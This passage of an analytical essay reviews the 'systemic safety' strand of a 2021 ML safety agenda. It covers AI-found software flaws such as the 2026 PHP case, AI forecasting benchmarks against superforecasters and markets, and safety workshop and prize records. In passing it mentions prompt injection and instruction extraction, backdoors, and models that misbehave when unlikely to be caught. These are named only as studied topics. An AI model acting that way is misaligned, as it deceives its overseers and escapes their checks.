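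On benchmarks, which are more controlled, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a system can reproduce known flaws in real programs. It scored 69.8 per cent on SEC-bench Pro and 39.5 per cent on ExploitGym. High scores are good news for defenders only if they get the model before attackers do. These results also don't show how well the model repairs complicated software that people depend on. OpenAI was still evaluating that when it published the scores.

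In June 2026, OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits. In this programme, security engineers use AI to examine real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and check each finding before passing it on. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that "discovery alone does not protect users". By October the engineers had identified hundreds of problems in 19 projects, which had accepted dozens of patches, according to HK01's *OpenAI查出PHP十年致命網絡漏洞* (2026). Some of the difference may be due to duplicates or minor problems, but it also suggests that repair is slower than discovery.

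The AI's contribution is hard to separate from that of the people using it. CIRCL's *Vulnerability Credits*, part of a public database of flaws, lists four advisories that credit GPT-5.5-Cyber and 26 under a single entry for Paul Bottinelli, who worked at Trail of Bits in collaboration with OpenAI. AI may also have helped find many of the flaws credited to people.

The surge in discovered software flaws has created a problem that the paper did not predict. The main public catalogue of flaws took eighteen and a half years to reach its first 100,000 entries. In 2026 it added 100,000 in 322 days, according to the security researcher Jerry Gamblin, quoted in The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026). The rate rose from about 15 a day to about 310. AI is probably not the only cause, since there is far more software than in 1999 and more organisations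 report flaws.

In March 2026 HackerOne, which manages rewards for people who report flaws, paused its programme for open-source software because maintainers could not keep up with the reports. According to The Hacker News, some AI-written reports describe nonexistent flaws plausibly enough to need checking. This resembles the base-rate problem in intrusion detection, because many false reports can leave maintainers with less time for real flaws.

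It is also hard to tell how much safer this work has made anyone. The National Academies found few measures that reliably predict how secure a system will be. A project that fixes 100 flaws may have thousands left, or it may have removed the only one attackers would have found.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The PHP case shows what AI could and could not add to a real defence. In 2024 a developer at the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, noticed signs of a memory problem while fixing something else. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit it but could not work out how. They also struggled to agree on a fix, because some options would break existing programs and others might introduce new weaknesses. HK01 reports that the foundation later called the resulting delay a "structural failure".

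On 30 July 2026 researchers at Calif, a security company, began to audit PHP with OpenAI's tools at the foundation's request. By 11 August one of them had established that attackers could exploit the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware. Wiz, another security company, independently found and reported both flaws that became PHP2Shell. Its researchers said that the work required was close to the limit of what people could do unaided, and that AI had substantially lowered that barrier, as Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports. Human judgement still mattered, because a person had decided where the AI should look, building on a similar bug from 2004, as the consultant Daniel Card points out in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*.

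This was not "clearly defensive" research, because it turned a suspected weakness into a working attack, but it also ended two years of delay. Tom's Hardware raises the possibility that nobody could have exploited the flaws without AI. Relying on that would have been safe only if attackers lacked similar tools. Wiz's discovery suggests that other groups could also have found the flaws, though this evidence is not fully independent, since Wiz used the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, along with its own AI agent and Google's Gemini.

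The repair took about two months and required major changes to PHP, and its release went badly. The flaws' catalogue numbers spread online on 20 October, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The PHP team brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October, but another company published software containing the fix more than six hours earlier. By the time of the official release, Fastly had seen tools named after the flaws scanning from more than 100 internet addresses. According to TechRadar, Amazon reported attacks four days before the patch, which would mean some attackers knew of the flaws before the leak.

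The damage was smaller than many experts had feared. ITPro reports that about three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The security company Dream traced break-ins at 25 servers, some of which allegedly belonged to organisations affiliated with the US government. Early warning and new filters probably helped, but the flaws were hard to exploit outside a laboratory. The limited damage is therefore only modest evidence that the defence worked. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed.

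When the flaws became public, 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). Censys estimated that more than half of the 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix in mid-November, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Another PHP release that month fixed 18 more vulnerabilities, so administrators had to update again.

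Hendrycks and colleagues warned that attackers might gain the upper hand, and the PHP case neither confirms nor refutes this. Defenders had a working attack two months before the public did, but they lost much of that advantage through leaks and slow updates. Because a patch protects only the servers on which someone installs it, attackers need to find only one server that its owner has neglected.

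The remedies were mostly organisational. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors for a language that supports much of the web. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* reports that the foundation has since recruited more people for security work and that its security team plans to decide by majority rather than unanimously. The team uses AI to find and confirm problems, but people decide what to report and how to repair it. The 2021 paper acknowledged that technical solutions have limits. In this case, better ML could not settle a disagreement about which programs to break or get millions of administrators to update.

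### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

Unlike the PHP flaws, these weaknesses are in the mathematics, so developers cannot remove them by correcting a program's code. They affect every program that uses the method, however carefully written, and users have to change to another method. Replacements already exist in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The US standards for it rely on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to move their systems to the new methods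 over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency also urged owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the change, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*.

The paper's directions for cyberdefence covered code, programs and networks, but not this kind of discovery in the underlying mathematics. The "clearly defensive" rule also fits cryptography poorly, because people trust a cryptographic method when experts have repeatedly tried and failed to break it. OpenAI and Anthropic defended their tests on these grounds, and argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

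They have limited access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This secrecy is reasonable while the affected cryptography is still in use, though it prevents outside experts from checking how serious the weaknesses are. How long the secrecy helps depends on how soon another laboratory makes the same discovery. If the weaknesses affect encryption, replacing the cryptography will not protect messages that somebody has already copied and stored.

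## What did the agenda ask of machine learning for institutional decisions, and how has that fared?

The other half of systemic safety concerns the people who decide what to do with ML systems. Hendrycks and colleagues took the Cold War's nuclear close calls as evidence that reliable technology is still dangerous if institutions make bad decisions. They wanted tools that would make rash decisions and accidental escalation less likely in crises, when the facts are uncertain and change quickly.

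"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" called this approach "speculative", which was fair. Language models were poor forecasters in 2021, and the paper gives no evidence that a better forecast would have averted any of those close calls.

### Forecasts and neglected considerations

Many decisions in government and military command depend on forecasts by people, who assign probabilities to geopolitical, epidemiological or industrial events over the next few months or years. Good forecasters combine information from many scattered sources. Hendrycks and colleagues thought ML systems might process more information than people, work faster, avoid partisanship and draw on more perspectives. They suggested testing such a system by having it predict pivotal historical events using only data from before those events.

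Forecasting requires someone to have thought of the question first, so the paper also proposed advisory systems that would identify questions and considerations decision-makers have missed. In a border crisis, for example, such a system might find similar past standoffs, report what share led to war (the base rate), and point out that a neutral neighbour controls the main supply route. Later versions might identify stakeholders, suggest options and note trade-offs.

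### How to score a forecast

Calibration, the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecasts come true, doesn't by itself make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones:

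Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. A 70 per cent forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50 per cent forecast scores 0.25 either way. Researchers average the scores over many questions, so a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 60 per cent. A forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect a score of 0.24, while one who says 100 per cent can expect 0.40, although both picked the more likely outcome. Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because some events are much easier to predict than others.

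### Autocast

Hendrycks and Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, soon tested its forecasting proposal by helping build Autocast, a benchmark that later had its own prize competition. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, collected its 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments. The questions included when the border between the United States and Canada would reopen and how many vacancies would arise on the US Supreme Court in 2021.

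These events were in the past, so a model might have read the answers. To prevent this, Zou and colleagues divided the questions by date and tested models only on those that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022. They also supplied more than 200 gigabytes of news articles in date order, and a model could retrieve only articles published before the question closed or resolved. One of their models imitated human forecasters by reading the most relevant article each day and revising its forecast.

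| Type of question | Best model | Human crowd | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false (accuracy) | 65.4% | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| Multiple choice (accuracy) | 36.9% | 81.0% | 22.1% |
| Numerical (error, lower is better) | 19.5% | 8.5% | 34.5% |

Access to news improved the results, and larger models tended to do better. The human figures are a demanding standard because they come from the crowd's last forecast before each question closed, when some answers were probably almost settled. But the models could use news from the same period and still did far worse. One of them, T5, had come close to human performance on other language benchmarks, which suggests that reading comprehension was not the main obstacle.

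### The trouble with testing on the past

Zou and colleagues pointed out that people cannot practise forecasting by estimating how likely the Soviet Union was to collapse, as seen from 1980, because they know what happened. A model trained only on earlier text could do so. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed a similar test, but it became harder to run as models improved, because the strongest models have usually been trained on text about the events. *AutoCast++* (2023), which tried a better way of choosing news articles for Autocast's questions, left out newer language models for this reason. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that telling a model to disregard what it knows does not reproduce real ignorance of later events.

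Web searches can also reveal the answer. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved search results while questions were open and repeated the searches after the questions resolved. Even with date filters, the new results practically stated the outcome for up to 92 per cent of the questions. For instance, a preview of a sports match may keep its original date after an editor replaces the text with the final score.

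Leaks like these make claims based on old questions less convincing. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that scored 0.108 on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved, against 0.111 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the system's developers found leaks in 1.65 per cent of search results, a small share, though one result can reveal an answer. To run the agenda's historical test properly now, researchers would need a model trained only on text from before the event and an archive that nobody has edited since.

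### Tests on open questions

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, avoids these leaks by using questions about events that have not happened yet. Some questions come from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. Others come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. In earlier results, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would catch up with them in late 2026.

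It took slightly less time. In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

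"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a human lead at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14 and 16 per cent, which makes a real human advantage more plausible.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, largely alone and with few updates, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest, but the criticism is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warned that comparing people and AI systems on different questions becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

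Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives people and AI systems the same new questions. In early 2026, ten professional forecasters and AI systems answered 99 such questions. The combined forecast of a team of leading AI systems scored 1.25 points below the professionals' combined forecast, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. But nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every AI system.

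AI systems then took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The contest covered only four months, and the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, but these results together show that AI has reached about the level of top human forecasters on questions that resolve within months.

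### Comparison with prediction markets

It is less clear how much information AI forecasters add to prediction market prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that GPT-4.5 mostly copied market prices when they were included in its prompt. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August 2026, 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the prices they were given, and none had demonstrably beaten them. The superforecasters had not either.

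On Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from prediction-market questions, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market scored 0.187, a difference within the margin of error. The test covered 1,367 events up to October 2025, and the models had access to the market's prices as well as the news. ForecastGym withheld the prices, and all four models it tested on questions from September 2026 did worse than the market. These models used a fairly simple setup, unlike the specialised systems at the top of the leaderboards.

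In ForecastGym, changing the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Where the gap between models and the market was large, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of it to missed public information as to misread information. A government with a weaker model and better sources might therefore forecast more accurately than one with the latest model.

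A forecasting system that only matched the market would still be useful to institutions, because many of their questions have no market. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from the start-up FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

The results are less encouraging for fast-moving crises, where Hendrycks and colleagues particularly wanted help. On Prophet Arena, several leading models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but traders overtook them as the outcome approached because they absorbed breaking news faster. The models in that test all had to use the same search tool, so newer systems that run their own searches may have narrowed the gap.

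The choice of questions is another limitation. About three-quarters of the Prophet Arena events were in sport, and *AIA Forecaster* criticizes other benchmarks for including questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings. But Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 markets on two large sites that could help people monitor dangers such as military strikes, disease outbreaks and bank failures. Predicting such dangers well would be better evidence for the agenda than predicting sports results.

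### From a probability to advice

Leaders often need to know what will happen if they choose one option rather than another, which calls for conditional forecasts. An AI system that predicts events well may be worse at these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based partly on conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. Experts there thought AI had since improved but still trailed the best superforecasters.

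Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Countries that put their forces on high alert may be more likely to be at war a month later partly because they already had reason to expect an attack. A leader could not learn from the forecast whether the alert itself makes war more likely. To study this difference between correlation and causation, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. They can then measure the true effect of a choice, which is almost never possible with historical events, though success in a game may not carry over to real governments.

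Forecasts about AI itself have been poor, which is a particular problem for an agenda about controlling it. In summer 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. That miss alone proves little, but Astral Codex Ten writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Forecasters usually make small adjustments to historical base rates, which may work badly when a technology is changing so fast.

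There is less evidence about systems that raise neglected considerations. Good Judgment notes that no benchmark measures how well AI systems decide which questions to ask. In its own trials, they wrote ambiguous questions, assumed that nonexistent data existed and missed the political context. But in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, who co-founded the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can formulate their own questions about the future. Both companies have a commercial interest, and without a shared test it is hard to tell whose account is more accurate.

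Some of the agenda's ideas appear in forecasting systems. Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to describe what would happen if nothing changed, and to give one scenario for each possible answer. ForecastGym searches for base rates and reasons the likely outcome might not happen. These steps help a system produce its own forecast, but an experienced official might already know everything they uncover.

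### Use by institutions

None of these benchmarks and tournaments measured whether a forecast improved anyone's decision. A suitable trial might give AI advice to some committees but not to others facing the same choice, then compare their decisions. It would have to measure actions as well as beliefs, because a minister can accept a new estimate and still keep the old policy.

Institutions have begun to buy AI forecasts. The Straits Times reports that Mantic has worked for the British government and supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation. But Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, said that hedge funds, which can act immediately on anything that might make money, are normally the quickest to buy. A government contract is evidence that officials wanted advice, but it doesn't show whether they followed it or made better decisions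 as a result.

### Over-reliance and risk-taking

Hendrycks and colleagues warned that people might rely too much on an accurate forecasting tool. They cited an article on risk compensation, people's tendency to take less care when they feel safer. A ministry that trusts its forecasts might dismiss the analysts who would have noticed a mistake. Good Judgment's answer is to keep people involved in all its work for clients. That helps only if those people have the time and knowledge to disagree with the system.

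Officials can also check an AI forecast against a prediction market, but this check is weaker if both rely on similar models. Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon. The market might then agree with the ministry's AI because both have made the same error.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warned that a forecast could encourage its users to take risks. Suppose a system gives a 5 per cent chance that a rival will retaliate against an attack. A commander who would have held back without that estimate may now go ahead. Even if the estimate is correct, the decision could be reckless, because retaliation might kill millions. Hendrycks and colleagues asked developers to present forecasts carefully but did not explain how. Showing the possible harm next to the probability would be a sensible start.

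### False security about rare events

A good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can judge the chances of rare disasters, and the Brier score makes this problem worse. A system could underestimate the probability of every catastrophe tenfold and still top a leaderboard, because a wrong probability adds, on average, only the square of its error to the score. If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance and a forecaster says 0.1 per cent, the average penalty is 0.009², or 0.000081. Saying 60 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent adds 0.01, more than 100 times as much.

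Researchers could use a logarithmic score, which heavily penalises forecasters when an event they called almost impossible happens. The two mistakes would then receive similar average penalties, about 0.014 and 0.020. But researchers would still have very few disasters to learn from. If 100 independent dangers each have a 1 per cent chance of occurring, there is about a 37 per cent chance that none will, in which case the forecaster who said 0.1 per cent will look right. Benchmarks may also leave out questions about such unlikely events. ForecastGym drops any market priced below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent, to keep only questions whose answers are still uncertain.

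The proposed advisory systems partly address this objection, since Hendrycks and colleagues intended them to uncover new sources of risk rather than refine estimates of familiar ones. A leader who learns of an overlooked danger can prepare for it without knowing its exact probability.

### Forecasts that nobody uses

Accurate forecasts may also have no effect. Astral Codex Ten observes that politicians are hard to persuade with forecasts, and suggests that people who work on AI safety would be more receptive. Forecasts might then improve grants and policy proposals, but they would not reach the 2021 paper's intended users, political leaders and command centres.

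The trouble may lie partly in the forecasts. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that decision-makers rarely know what to do with the probability of a single outcome. They also need to know why the outcome has that probability and what would change it. Human experts are often too slow and expensive to explore many alternatives, but an AI system can answer repeated follow-up questions.

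This is the best case for combining the paper's two proposals, but a persuasive explanation can be wrong. In their section on monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues noted that language models gave fluent explanations that were entirely fabricated. Models have improved greatly since then, but an official still cannot assume that the stated reasons produced the forecast. One simple check is to alter a fact described as decisive in the explanation and see whether the forecast changes.

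## Did systemic safety receive fewer papers, workshops and prizes within the ML safety community?

An early public preview of the agenda omitted systemic safety, the fourth area. Hendrycks (2021), in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, introduced the agenda paper on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group, and the website AIhub republished the post on 26 October. The post covers robustness, monitoring and alignment, with two example problems for each. It discusses ambulances in front of green lights, backdoors in face-recognition systems and the boat race, but not defending computer networks or improving institutions' decisions.

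Hendrycks called the three areas "a subset of the paper's directions" and gave no reason for the choice. A short preview has to leave things out, but the post mentions several other problems that it does not discuss, such as calibration and emergent capabilities, and never mentions the fourth area. Someone who read only the post could easily have thought that ML safety had three parts. One blog post is weak evidence of neglect, and the records of workshops and prizes allow a better test.

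### Papers at the 2022 workshop

The ML Safety Workshop, held at NeurIPS on 9 December 2022, asked for papers on systemic safety as well as the 2021 paper's other three areas. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, where researchers present accepted papers. The organisers, Hendrycks among them, included three of the 2021 paper's four authors. The call for papers, which Hendrycks posted on a forum under the name Dan H, gave examples of systemic safety.

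The workshop's page lists 133 posters without sorting them by area, so the figures below are an original count based on titles alone. The strict count includes only titles that name a tool for cyberdefence or for better institutional judgement, or work meant to encourage cooperation. Three qualify. Two are about malware detectors, and the third describes an environment in which artificial agents learn to detect and penalise betrayal. No title is plainly about forecasting for institutions.

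The broad count adds eight titles that touch in some other way on the setting in which ML systems operate. Two are about relations between agents, two about safety engineering and two about automated decisions. Of the last two, one is about poisoning a system that sets energy prices and the other is about cryptographically auditing models that several parties train together.

| Titles | Posters | Share of 133 |
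|---|---|---|
| With "robust", "attack", "poison" or a form of "adversary" | 50 | 38% |
| With "reward", "side effect" or a form of "align" | 16 | 12% |
| On anomalies, outliers, novelty or out-of-distribution data | 10 | 8% |
| On systemic safety, strict count | 3 | 2% |
| On systemic safety, broad count | 11 | 8% |

The first three rows correspond only roughly to robustness, alignment and monitoring. A few of the papers on attacks are about backdoors, which the 2021 agenda placed under monitoring, and one of the malware papers is in both the first and fourth rows because it is about attacks on the detectors. Another 55 titles match none of the first four rows. Even so, anomaly detection, a single topic within monitoring, had about three times as many posters as all of systemic safety on the strict count.

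The 2021 agenda's areas differed in size, so it would be unfair to expect each to have an equal share of the posters. Systemic safety accounted for two of the agenda's twelve problems, so a proportional share of the 133 posters would be about 22. The broad count is half of that, and the strict count is about a seventh. The strict count would be badly wrong only if about 19 papers on systemic safety had titles about something else.

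The title *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho et al., 2022) suggests systemic safety, and the broad count includes the paper, but its abstract supports leaving it out of the strict count. The paper studies the prescription drug monitoring programmes that many US states operate, several of which rely on a risk score produced by ML. It therefore concerns public institutions handling an ML system, as the category requires. But it examines that system with an established method of hazard analysis, whereas systemic safety means using ML as the remedy. Other abstracts might support adding papers to the strict count.

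The count also includes only accepted papers, so a low number could reflect few submissions or a high rejection rate. It covers only one workshop in one year.

### Talks and awards at the workshop

None of the six invited talks had a title about systemic safety. Sharon Li spoke about shifts in the data that models encounter, Bo Li about trustworthy ML, Dorsa Sadigh about aligning robots' representations with people's, David Krueger about failures of specification, and David Bau about editing models directly. Sam Bowman's talk, "What's the deal with AI safety?", was general enough that it could have covered systemic safety. Speakers may also have discussed it during the closing panel. The choice of talks reveals more about the organisers than the posters do, because organisers choose their speakers but can accept only the papers that people submit.

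The awards are harder to assess. *Large Language Model Misbehavior is Dangerous*, from the software company AE Studio, reports that ten papers received a best paper award. AE Studio staff won one in the adversarial robustness category for showing how simple inputs can divert a language model from its task or make it reveal its instructions. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* identifies a second winner, an alignment paper on penalties that discourage an agent from causing side effects.

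AE Studio also lists the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the winners. His name appears on only one poster, about strategies that defeat professional-level Go programs, so a third award probably also went to robustness. The other seven winners remain unidentified. Even a complete list without systemic safety would prove little, because ten winners drawn at random from the 133 posters would have a 79 per cent chance of including none of the three strict candidates.

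### An earlier comparison

The imbalance is older than the agenda. The Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) sorts the 35 papers accepted for a safety workshop at another large ML conference:

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
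| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |

These topics account for 34 papers, so at most one paper was on cyberdefence, forecasting or anything else. Adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, made up 40 per cent of the total. According to the Future of Life Institute, half of the submissions on near-term safety were about them, so the accepted papers were skewed too. A panel at the same workshop recommended work on improving cybersecurity, which suggests that some people in the field wanted such research before it became a heading in the 2021 agenda.

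The two workshops used different classifications, and the 2019 organisers had not asked for systemic safety by name. Still, 40 per cent of papers in 2019 were on adversarial examples and 38 per cent of titles in 2022 were on robustness and attacks, so the new category probably did not draw much work away from robustness. Later workshops offer no better comparison. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran one at NeurIPS in December 2024 that received 51 submissions, but it covered the safety of AI agents rather than the four areas.

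### The prizes announced in 2022

Announced prize money suggests the opposite. In autumn 2022 the ML Safety Newsletter, which CAIS publishes, devoted an issue to competitions, and the largest research prize among them was for forecasting, a systemic safety topic.

| Competition | Closest area | Announced prizes | What entrants had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocast | Systemic safety | $625,000 | Build models that forecast world events |
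| Inverse Scaling Prize | Monitoring | $250,000 | Find tasks on which larger models do worse |
| Moral uncertainty | Alignment | $100,000 | Build models that recognise morally ambiguous cases |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | Monitoring | $50,000 | Detect hidden backdoors |
| NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop | All four | $100,000 | Write a strong paper, or explain its bearing on existential risk |

These prizes total $1,125,000, and forecasting accounts for 56 per cent of that. The table leaves out a prize from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, because that prize rewarded arguments about the future of AI rather than ML research.

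The forecasting prize almost certainly counts as systemic safety. The newsletter listed it under "Improve Institutional Decision-Making with ML", which is close to the 2021 paper's description of the problem. One sample question asked whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental missile before 2023. Going by the announcements alone, it is therefore false that systemic safety received less prize money. However, all of that money was for the decision-making half of the category, and the list included no separate competition for cyberdefence, the other half.

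### What became of the forecasting competition

The competition used Zou and colleagues' benchmark, on which models were still far behind human forecasters. A warm-up round worth $100,000 was to come first, leaving $525,000 for later. The warm-up opened on 14 September 2022, and the newsletter gave its closing date as 10 February 2023. The Autocast competition page gives 17 April, so the organisers must have extended the round. The page lists no later phase.

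The competition's funding was uncertain from an early stage. On the last day of 2022, hrosspet (2022) asked in *Source of funding*, a thread on the competition's forum, whether CAIS had received the prize money from FTX, which had collapsed in November. The organisers replied ten days later without mentioning FTX. They said they were still waiting for a decision from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, and that CAIS would pay for "the 125K round" if Open Philanthropy could not. They did not explain why this sum was larger than the $100,000 announced for the warm-up. Four months after the launch, they could guarantee at most a fifth of the $625,000.

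The organisers also thought that Open Philanthropy might prefer to turn Autocast into a competition at NeurIPS 2023. The Center for AI Safety helped host a competition there, but it was the Trojan competition again, with a new track on attacking language models. More than 125 teams made over 3,400 submissions.

There is no known public record of a winner, a payment or a main round for Autocast. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* lists the organisation's past projects, including the NeurIPS workshop, the 2022 Trojan competition and awards for adversarial robustness at a computer-vision conference, but not Autocast. The main round therefore probably did not take place, though CAIS may have paid the winners of the warm-up without publishing a list.

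A 2023 grant doesn't settle the question. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records $1,433,000 for CAIS, partly for prizes in safety competitions at NeurIPS 2022. That description fits the Trojan competition and perhaps the workshop awards better than Autocast, which ran separately from the conference, although its benchmark paper appeared there. The grant also supported a workshop on adversarial robustness.

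The smaller competitions are better documented. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) estimates the value of the Trojan competition and the workshop, using award budgets of $50,000 and $100,000 respectively. These figures are model inputs rather than records of payment, but they match the announcements, and at least two workshop winners publicised their awards.

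If CAIS paid for the warm-up and nothing else, forecasting received $100,000 or $125,000, about as much as the workshop offered across all four areas. Forecasting may also have received nothing. The other announced prizes may not all have been paid in full either, so a ranking by money paid isn't possible. The announcement shows what the organisers hoped to fund in 2022, but it is poor evidence of what researchers in systemic safety received.

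### The cancelled benchmark prize

A different competition did fail because of FTX. The newsletter had announced a further $500,000 competition for benchmarks, the standard tests ML researchers use to compare models. It was supported through the Future Fund and was to accept entries until August 2023. In early 2023, another safety newsletter, *Robustness and Evolution*, still described it as underway, under the name SafeBench.

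Oliver Z, who handled recruitment and programmes for CAIS, later wrote that "due to the FTX Collapse, the competition was no longer funded". The comment does not name the competition, but it was almost certainly a reply to readers of the benchmark prize's announcement. They had asked whether the prize was still open, and someone had replied that it was cancelled and that Oliver Z could say more. The comment should therefore not be taken as an explanation of what happened to Autocast.

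The benchmark prize had invited ideas in four research categories, with Hendrycks's *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* as a guide. Every area therefore lost a chance at the money when the prize was cancelled, so the cancellation does not show that funders valued systemic safety less than the others.

### SafeBench in 2025

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) revived the idea with a new sponsor, Schmidt Sciences, and half the money. The second SafeBench, which called the fourth area "Safety Applications", attracted nearly 100 entries. CAIS announced eight winners in a 2025 newsletter issue, *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. It did not publish each winner's category, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

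| Winner | Prize | What it tests | Closest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Performance on 40 professional-level hacking exercises | Systemic safety or monitoring |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether AI agents resist malicious instructions in the data they read | Robustness |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How susceptible language models are to backdoors | Monitoring |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether AI agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in web applications | Systemic safety or monitoring |
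| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether attacks on text models also work on models that accept images | Robustness |
| Poser | $20,000 | Methods for spotting models that misbehave when unlikely to be caught | Alignment or monitoring |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What models know about themselves and their circumstances | Monitoring |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether models can correct errors in biological laboratory protocols | Systemic safety or monitoring |

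Three of the eight winners belong to systemic safety if the area is interpreted generously. They received $90,000, or 36 per cent of the prize money. Robustness received $70,000, and so did monitoring if Poser is classed as alignment. Under these classifications, systemic safety received more prize money than any other area.

Under the 2021 definition, by contrast, systemic safety had no winners. That definition requires using ML to reduce a danger in the setting, whereas these three benchmarks measure abilities that could create one. CVE-Bench rewards an agent for breaking into a web application, and BioLP-bench tests skills that could help either a careful biologist or someone making a weapon. The 2021 agenda placed screening models for such abilities under monitoring. Developers can use the results to decide who should have access to a model, and the Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic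 and government institutes in the US and the UK have used Cybench in their evaluations. These uses are valuable, but they are not systemic safety work such as building an intrusion detector or repairing code.

On its page about the winners, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described every category as "well-represented" among both the entries and the winning benchmarks. This is true of the fourth category only if at least some of the tests of hacking and biology count toward it, as CAIS evidently thought they did. Robustness drew the most entries, though CAIS gave no figures. None of the winners concerned forecasting or the decisions of institutions, the subject of the largest prize announced in 2022.

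### The National Science Foundation's programme

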